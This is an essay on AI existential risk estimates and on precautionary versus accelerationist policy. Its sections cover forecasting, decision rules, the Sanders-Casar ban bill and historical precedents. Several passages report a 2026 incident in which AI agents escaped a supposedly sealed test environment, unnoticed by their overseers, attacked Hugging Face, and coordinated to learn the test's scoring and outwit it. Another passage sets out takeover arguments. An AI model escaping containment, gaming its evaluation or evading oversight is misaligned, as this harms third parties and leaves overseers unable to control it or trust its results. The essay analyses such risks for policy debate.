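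Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. For AI, proposed comparisons include the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but nobody can infer from either whether developers can build superintelligence or will lose control of it. A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers, for example, can extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have seen to the rare large ones, because the process is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a tested model of either.

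The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. One common way to score forecasts uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They calculate that under this rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F outscore G.

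The number is that large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions obscures the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, they score identically except on risks below 1%. About 100,000 questions are then enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns such a risk. So scoring is less hopeless than the essay suggests. But even 1,000 settled questions about rare dangers would take a long time to collect, and skill at predicting floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

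Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers. Forecasters who are unsure have a reason to err upwards, since the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

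The one partial test so far weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the superforecasters deserve more trust than the AI experts. In 2025 FRI revisited the short-range questions from its tournament, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, and it happened that July. This does not show that the higher risk estimates are right, because FRI found no link between people's accuracy on such questions and their estimates of existential risk.

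Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on their newsletter's old site, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He was happy with policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

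A government that declines to estimate the risk must still decide whether to take precautions. If an effective precaution is worth its cost whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the probability were lower. A commenter on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus therefore proposes working out the probability at which the decision would change before asking about the risk. Judging whether the risk is above that threshold is easier than estimating it exactly.

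Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that a single probability of doom does not show policymakers how much a measure would reduce the risk. The estimate already includes the forecaster's guess about what companies and governments will do. A low estimate may come from someone who expects strict regulation, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a reason not to regulate. Most surveys do not separate forecasters' views of the danger from their guesses about how companies and governments will respond.

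Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures are far less precise than they look, and it is fair to ask governments for reasons they can explain in public. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting development also depends on their premise about the burden of proof, which is a political view and does not follow from the weakness of the forecasts.

### When the argument itself is wrong

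Experts sometimes do have a theory and calculate a very small risk from it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about such calculations in *Probing the Improbable* can be put in a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

An argument about a risk provides only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. The sound case contributes about one in a billion and the flawed case one in a million, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's own figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total, so the experts would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

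A risk estimate can be wrong because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the arithmetic contains a slip. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb treated one form of lithium in it as inert. That lithium reacted, and the bomb exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the roughly 6 they had expected.

People can guard against this kind of error by using several arguments, as physicists did when they assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. To answer the fear of a disastrous black hole, they argued that the collider would probably create none, and that any it did create should evaporate almost at once. They added that cosmic rays have struck dense stars at still higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. This last argument holds even if the others fail. If three arguments each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being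 wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. If they shared a mistaken assumption, that chance could be close to one in 1,000 again. Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of the collider's safety work but did not regard it as infallible. They also stressed that a flaw in a safety argument means only that the argument no longer rules out the disaster, not that the disaster will happen.

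AI developers have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, because no natural process has been running superintelligences for billions of years without harm. A developer who wants to show that a test is safe has to rely on assumptions about its own software and staff. Suppose it calculates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model escapes a sealed test environment, but there is a 5% chance that the environment is not sealed, in which case the model would have a 20% chance of escaping. The true risk is then about 1%, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the environment is not sealed.

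The formula can also lower an estimate. If an argument for doom gives a 50% risk but has a 40% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is flawed, the overall risk is 32%. Doubt about arguments moves extreme estimates, high or low, towards the middle, which is one reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain either way.

### Several developers judging the same step

So far the question has been how wrong one judgement may be. But several companies can build frontier models, and a dangerous step needs only one of them to take it. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

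1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%

If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, the chance that at least one would make that mistake is 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. Even if no party is reckless or selfish, each estimates the value of a step with some error, and the one that overestimates it most is the one that acts. The more parties there are, the larger the biggest overestimate is likely to be.

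The 41% applies if the developers' mistakes are unrelated. If all five relied on the same test and always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong step would fall to 10%. If they shared a verdict half of the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25%. Correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes the other developers less useful as a check. If the five agreed to go ahead only when at least three of them judged the step safe, they would wrongly go ahead in fewer than 1 case in 100 with independent errors. With identical errors, the vote would make no difference, and they would still wrongly go ahead in 1 case in 10.

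Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which a party gives up some of its discretion and leans towards what the group would decide. Sharing information also helps, since a developer may learn why the others held back. Giving every party a veto only reverses the curse, because one party's false alarm can then block a safe step. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe step, at least one will block it 41% of the time.

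AI developers' errors are probably far from independent, because the companies use similar methods and run many of the same benchmarks, and staff move between them. An experiment with language models shows how little a large number of correlated answers can add. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers centred on about 10%, twice the median of the 2023 survey round used for comparison. The researchers warn that these are not independent judgements. The answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts, and choices that developers made in aligning the models, so treating them as 241 further opinions would mostly mean counting the same influences repeatedly.

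### What developers got wrong in 2026

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence about developers' own judgement. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to isolate them from the outside world. Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening, according to a Bloomberg article reported by the Greek site Insider.gr. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it.

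OpenAI had assumed that the environment was sealed and that its staff would notice if something went wrong, and both assumptions failed together. The later investigations also found gaps in its testing procedures. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, so they seem to have shared a blind spot rather than OpenAI simply having bad luck. A vote among developers would not have caught this kind of correlated error.

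A single surprise like this should change an estimate greatly. Suppose someone is 95% confident that a test environment leaks only once in 10,000 tests, and sees a 5% chance that it leaks once in 100. If the next test leaks, the probability of the higher rate rises from 5% to about 84%. Developers who have run many tests without a leak should change their estimates less, provided that they would have noticed a leak, which the July incident casts doubt on.

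The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were mainly pursuing a test score and an attack on a company's computers is far from a takeover. They do show that in the spring the industry set P(not A) too low for a developer's claim that a model is contained.

None of the estimates in the table takes account of this, because FRI's panel closed on 10 June and the AI Impacts answers were already more than a year old. A later survey by the news site Cybernews, from 1 to 9 October, had only 103 respondents. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is not obviously higher than before, and the sample differs too much from the AI Impacts one to reveal a trend.

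### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI advances quickly while good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm. The AI Impacts survey is a small example of how slowly evidence arrives. Its most recent answers took more than 18 months to appear, and in that time developers released several generations of models.

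Better surveys would not remove the dilemma, because the missing evidence is mostly experience with systems that do not exist yet. But the dilemma is more serious for some measures than for others. If an effective precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, every median in the table justifies it, although the median for the sceptics in FRI's disagreement study only just does. If it is worth taking only above 5%, some medians justify it and others do not. Governments considering precautions of this second kind face deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them.

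## What does the precautionary position ask for, and why?

The precautionary position holds that governments should restrict the development of superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe, even while the danger is unproven. Parties who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on who bears the burden of proof. The position draws on the precautionary principle, which environmental law has used for decades. That principle has several forms, with very different requirements.

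### Weak, strong and catastrophic versions

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, lack of proof is no reason for inaction. Governments adopted this form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and only to cost-effective measures. Under this rule, a government may require tests of frontier models before anyone has shown that such models could cause a catastrophe. Few people object to that, but the rule leaves governments to work out which measures are cost-effective, so it is compatible with both a six-week delay and a ban.

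The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, as in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. A developer would have to show with good evidence that a system is safe before building it, and otherwise could not build it. Drug regulators already work this way. But a drug company can collect evidence from a few hundred volunteers, and any harm from the drug is limited to them. A developer of superintelligence may not be able to run a trial that limits harm in this way.

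Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Regulators who refuse a genetically modified crop until its makers prove it safe may prolong a famine the crop would have relieved, and nobody can prove that the refusal is safe either. He thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The same objection applies to AI, since a regulator who demands proof that building superintelligence is safe should also demand proof that not building it is safe, and nobody can supply either proof.

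Sunstein kept a narrower version of the principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argued that regulators should take special care against extreme worst cases even when they cannot estimate the probability, provided they also count the precaution's costs and the dangers it creates. This version avoids much of the paralysis, since lost profits and a late product are not catastrophes, but the paralysis returns if holding back could also be catastrophic, for instance because a hostile state builds superintelligence first. Supporters of precaution then have to argue, on grounds other than the principle itself, that building is the greater danger.

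### Three rules, three answers

Two well-known decision rules need no probabilities. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret is based on how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Suppose a government can build superintelligence fast, build it slowly with more testing, or never build it. The payoffs below are invented. The −80 is an average that assumes slow developers stop in time in 84 of 100 dangerous cases and lose 500 in each of the other 16.

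| Option | If people can control it | If they cannot | Expected value at a 5% danger | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | −500 | 70 | −500 | 500 |
| Build slowly | 70 | −80 | 62.5 | −80 | 80 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Expected value favours building fast, minimax regret favours building slowly, and maximin favours never building. The expected-value choice changes to building slowly if the probability that people cannot control the system is above about 7%, and to never building if it is above about 47%. Maximin favours never building whether that probability is one in a billion or one in two. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

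A different weakness of minimax regret is that its recommendation can depend on how someone lists the possibilities. If we divide the uncontrollable case in two, by whether slow developers stop in time, building slowly has a possible regret of 500. The largest regret from never building is still 100, so the recommendation switches to never building. The facts have not changed, and the expected value of building slowly is still 62.5.

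The table also assumes that a decision never to build the system prevents it from being built. If a rival might build it anyway, never building could also end at −500, and maximin would no longer give a reason to prefer that choice.

### When maximin makes sense

Applied to every decision, maximin would rule out everyday risks such as crossing a street, so its defenders have to say when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did so in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), building on conditions that John Rawls had set out. Gardiner would use maximin when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also requires that the threats be realistic.

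Superintelligence comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, because the estimates differ widely and little supports them. The threat is also realistic enough to count, since the heads of the leading companies take it seriously and the companies' models have already broken out of test environments.

The cautious option must itself avoid unacceptable outcomes, including extinction. A ban on superintelligence might not, because it could fail, or it could succeed only under a world authority that nobody can remove.

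The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with ordinary medical progress, but someone dying of a disease that only much better medicine could cure has a great deal to gain from superintelligence. The loss also depends on how long the restriction lasts. A permanent ban gives up all the gains, while a pause of a few years postpones most of them, although some people die waiting. Gardiner's test therefore supports a temporary prohibition much better than a permanent one.

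### Outcomes nobody has listed

All three rules compare only the outcomes that somebody thought to include. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a "residual state" for everything nobody has described. They give each state a degree of membership from 0 to 1, which expresses how far it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so an analyst can take an unforeseen outcome more seriously without taking any other less seriously.

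They then weight payoffs or regrets by membership. This works for adding up payoffs and for minimax regret, but it can break maximin. If every payoff is positive, a state with zero membership has a weighted payoff of zero, which is lower than that of any possible state. The impossible state then counts as the worst case for every option, so all the options tie.

Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but an analyst may be able to put limits on the difference in payoff between two options. For example, an analyst could compare building slowly with never building, using the figures in the table. Suppose the controllable case has a membership of 1, the uncontrollable case 0.5 and the residual state 0.2, and that if something unforeseen happens, never building turns out better by between 50 and 400.

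Counting only the listed outcomes, building slowly is ahead by 1 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = 30. The residual state reduces this lead by between 0.2 × 50 = 10 and 0.2 × 400 = 80. Because the reduction could be smaller or larger than 30, the sum of the weighted payoffs doesn't determine whether building slowly is better.

Minimax regret does give a recommendation, but including the residual state, a single unforeseen outcome with a low weight, reverses it. Without that state, the largest weighted regret is 40 for building slowly and 70 for never building, so the rule favours building slowly. Including it raises the figure for building slowly to 80, so the rule favours never building.

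The reversal depends on the upper limit of 400, which nobody can check, and on the assumption that surprises will do more harm to those who build than to those who don't. Dominitz and Manski take that assumption from an earlier paper by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which the case for precaution holds "if most surprises are unpleasant". They apply it to climate policy, where warming may turn out worse than every existing model predicts. The assumption is also plausible for AI accidents, but surprises in medicine are sometimes welcome, and a world without superintelligence might have nasty surprises too. Someone who expected those could reverse the limits and get the opposite advice. The method makes the assumption behind precaution explicit but provides no evidence for it.

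### Tiny chances of vast losses

However small the probability of a loss, the C/L rule recommends a precaution at any given cost if the loss is large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a story two years later. In the story, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger will almost certainly break the promise, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. If extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss, anyone with a story about how a technology might end the world could invoke the rule to demand that everyone stop using it.

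The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy, which he called the dismal theorem (2009). When people have little data about extreme outcomes, the probabilities they assign to larger and larger losses may fall too slowly to offset the size of those losses. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each loss were instead 20 times less likely than the one before, the total would be 2. Weitzman showed that under common economic assumptions, the slow decline in probability can make the expected benefit of a precaution infinite.

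One way to avoid this problem is to cap the loss. If no loss can exceed a million, the expected loss in the first example is 6. But the answer then depends on the cap, as Weitzman recognised. For extinction, the cap depends on how much someone thinks humanity's whole future is worth, and people's estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

Supporters of precaution reply that the estimates for AI are not tiny. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement gave a median of 0.12%, or about 1 in 800, and most survey medians are well above that. People buy fire insurance against smaller risks. This is a good answer to the charge that all worry about superintelligence is a Pascal's mugging, but it is a weaker defence of a measure that lowers the risk only slightly. If one country's ban cut a 10% risk by a thousandth, to 9.99%, its backers would be relying on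 a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ban would prevent a catastrophe.

People could also appeal to vast stakes to demand that everyone build superintelligence at once, claiming that it has a minute chance of saving humanity from some other disaster. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps with such appeals on either side, though people still have to judge what is realistic.

### The case for prohibition

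In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system will end up wanting, because they train it by adjusting its numerical parameters until it performs well. They think it would probably want things that conflict with human survival. If it were much more capable than people, it would win that conflict, and nobody would get a second attempt. They conclude that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, so their argument does not rely on small probabilities.

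At a probability like that, never building is the best choice even by expected value. The argument's weakness is its confidence, since every step has to hold. Someone who was 80% sure of each of four successive steps would be only 41% sure of the conclusion. In the table, a 41% probability still favours building slowly over never building, though it rules out building fast. Institute staff have also helped to draft a treaty against premature superintelligence.

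The Superintelligence Statement, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the statement's backers include former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Admiral Mike Mullen.

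The consensus condition applies the strong principle to AI. The public support condition addresses a different complaint, that developers impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. The Statement doesn't specify how to measure either one. Researchers disagree so much about the danger that consensus could take decades. A small group of dissenters might block it for good or be ignored, depending on who decides what counts as broad. The Statement at least allows the ban to end, which fits Gardiner's test better than a permanent ban would.

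Miotti wants an international prohibition on AI vastly more capable than people because he sees no technical way for people to stay in control of it. He argues that engineers cannot yet explain how their models work inside, and that capabilities are growing faster than the research meant to control them. Even if one company solved the problem, another could still go ahead without the solution.

He also thinks governments could enforce a ban for now. Advanced AI needs chips that come almost entirely from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, and satellites can see the huge data centres that use the chips. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware might let developers build superintelligence without such visible facilities, so he has a reason to act early even if superintelligence is not close. In September he repeated the demand in *Governments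 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), arguing that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

Lord Hunt, a former British minister, makes a more diplomatic case in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He says companies keep racing because each fears that the others will, and notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Hunt wants Britain to lead the negotiations, as it helped to do with treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. He would still let governments encourage useful AI and would regulate only the most powerful models. His examples show that states can agree to restrict dangerous technologies, but chemical weapons and landmines offered little beyond a military advantage, while superintelligence could also bring wealth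 and cures.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would turn much of this into law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the ban on 3 September and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders had already proposed a narrower bill on 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would place a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

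Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the announcement, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release on introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The change seems to remove AI that merely equals people from that part of the ban. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity.

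Even the later wording covers systems well below superintelligence in the usual sense. A system slightly better than people in most fields would be illegal, and the release does not specify whether the comparison is with average people or experts.

The bill would also pause work on weaker systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers AI trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Read literally, this rule might stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault. The pause has no fixed end date,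 and a president who disliked the department could prolong it by being slow to staff the department.

After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop or release advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that officials could order a dangerous system disabled or disconnected from the internet. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their permission to operate. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence abroad.

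Several employees of AI companies support it. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. This is close to an argument for maximin. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, instead calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present path. If that means a more than 50% chance that people cannot control the system, expected value in the table also favours never building it.

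The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee after its introduction on 23 September, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee a day later. Both are still there. They have little chance in the present Congress and will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda. President Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations the day before Sanders introduced the bill that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

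On 30 November, Casar renewed his call for a ban in response to Amodei's second essay on pacing. Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Common Dreams also reports a reply from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that regulators cannot approve models one by one because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model could do in future, so official approval might only make dangerous development look safe. Their objection to Amodei's plan also applies to part of the Sanders-Casar bill, because the new department would have to approve models using the same unreliable tests once the pause ended.

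### What happened at Asilomar

Biologists once paused a promising line of research before it had harmed anyone. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

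The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated danger. For some experiments this meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as evidence came in. In one experiment, published in 1979, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself.

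The general pause lasted about seven months. Most of the fears proved unfounded, but the pause did fairly little harm, and scientists used the time to agree on safeguards. Asilomar is a much stronger precedent for a short pause with a definite task than for a permanent ban.

AI differs from the biologists' case in how safely it can be tested and who funds it. Biologists could study a feared organism on mice in a sealed laboratory, with little risk to anyone outside. A superintelligence might be able to defeat its containment, and weakening it to make the test safe would remove the abilities that needed testing. Most of the biologists also depended on public grants, which governments could withhold, and few had a commercial stake in the result. Company scientists already dominate AI, and Berg warned in 2008 that this kind of agreement has to come before they dominate a field.

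Asilomar did not restrain everyone either. In the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.

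## Why do accelerationists think delay is the greater danger?

Accelerationists think faster development is better because delay does more harm than good or is itself more dangerous. They start from the problem Sunstein saw in the strong precautionary principle. If holding back can also kill people, those who favor it must justify their choice too.

The position took its present form in 2022 and 2023. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published online in July 2022, is the founding text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. One founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as Beff Jezos until Forbes revealed his identity. The notes draw on thermodynamics and describe life as matter rearranging itself to extract energy from its surroundings. The founders saw the growth of intelligence as a continuation of this process and thought people should help it along. But a description of how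 matter behaves can't show what anyone ought to do, and the movement owes its influence more to its admirers than to this argument. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among them.

Andreessen wrote the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He apparently still stands by it, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reposted a discussion of it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), on 1 January 2026.

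### Lives and growth lost while waiting

Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as 404 Media reports. In an earlier essay on a16z's website, he described developing AI as a moral obligation to our children and our future.

Delaying AI could lead to a very large number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually leads to cures that would prevent a third of those deaths, and a six-week delay in AI makes every cure arrive six weeks later, about 2.3 million more people would die. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how long a delay could be worthwhile, given losses of this kind.

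The argument is weakest in assuming that every cure would be six weeks late. A new drug also needs trials, approval and factories, any of which may delay it longer than the AI does. Andreessen himself thinks that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional rather than technological, according to a summary of a more recent discussion by a16z. If he is right, a model that arrives in January instead of November may delay a cure by much less than six weeks. Specialised medical AI might also find some cures without superintelligence.

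Calling delay "murder" equates blocking a rescue with killing. That comparison is easier to justify for a government that forbids research than for a company that decides to wait, although a patient loses just as much in either case.

Andreessen argues that markets and technology lift people out of poverty and that each advance funds the next. He calls this the "techno-capital machine" (Fortune, 2023) and believes it spirals upward without end. US Vice President JD Vance made a similar case at a summit in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Unlike a patient's death, a delay in economic growth is recoverable. If growth starts two years late and then follows the same path, people still reach every later level of wealth, but two years late.

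### A rival state or a world authority

In 2023 Andreessen argued that the "single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance in the technology. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2023) summary, Andreessen reasons that China sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that model around the world.

The Trump administration now gives competition with China as its main reason for opposing a slowdown. Vance said in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the administration named its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Later that month, Trump promised the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence. But the administration is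 much more willing to restrict who may use AI models than to slow their development. It has required export licences for two of Anthropic's models and influenced who gets new ones.

The argument that delay would let China win assumes that China would carry on if America slowed down, and that the winner could control what it had built. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it first. The length of the delay matters too. If America leads by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, while a two-year halt that China ignored would use up all of it.

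Some accelerationists are more afraid of whoever would enforce a halt than of AI itself. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, argued in 2025 that fear of AI and other existential risks could lead people to accept a single world government, which he considers a grave danger. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

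The argument that enforcing a ban could lead to permanent tyranny deserves weight, because such tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. If a ban lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but added two points of risk that its enforcers would seize power for good, it would make matters worse. The strength of this objection depends on the proposal. A company can postpone a training run without giving anyone new authority, and a legislature can abolish a national licensing agency. The objection applies much more strongly to a permanent worldwide ban, because its enforcers would have to monitor computing everywhere for as long as it lasted.

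### Whether the catastrophe scenarios are mistaken

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong because they expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the leading models were staying close together. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect a slower transformation.

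The comparison with a toaster has held up poorly. A chess program is not alive, but it still works towards checkmate, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows that software can also pursue a harmful aim. Sacks's claim is easier to test. A close race between companies is evidence against one model suddenly pulling away, but not against several companies each building something dangerous.

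### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

The best evidence that caution can kill comes from nuclear power. An earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and by May 2012 Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examined whether people died because they could no longer afford as much heating.

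Much else changed in Japan after the earthquake, including public campaigns to save energy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. The study instead used differences between regions. Before the accident, nuclear power supplied none of the electricity in some regions and as much as 44% in others, so prices later rose by different amounts. The government had to approve each increase based on the companies' costs, so household demand did not drive the changes. The study used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014, and adjusted for each city's usual seasonal patterns and for nationwide changes.

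A 10% rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3% two months later, and the response was clearest in winter. Each day below 0°C raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.67%, compared with a mild day. Freezing weather also killed more people when electricity was more expensive, mostly through heart and circulatory disease. The higher prices caused an estimated 320 deaths a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities studied have 28% of Japan's population, and extrapolating to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths over the same period.

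Neidell and colleagues conclude that the higher prices killed more people than the accident, to which they attribute 130 projected deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. That conclusion relies on their national extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities they studied are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362. The extrapolation assumes that people elsewhere faced similar cold and cut their heating by as much.

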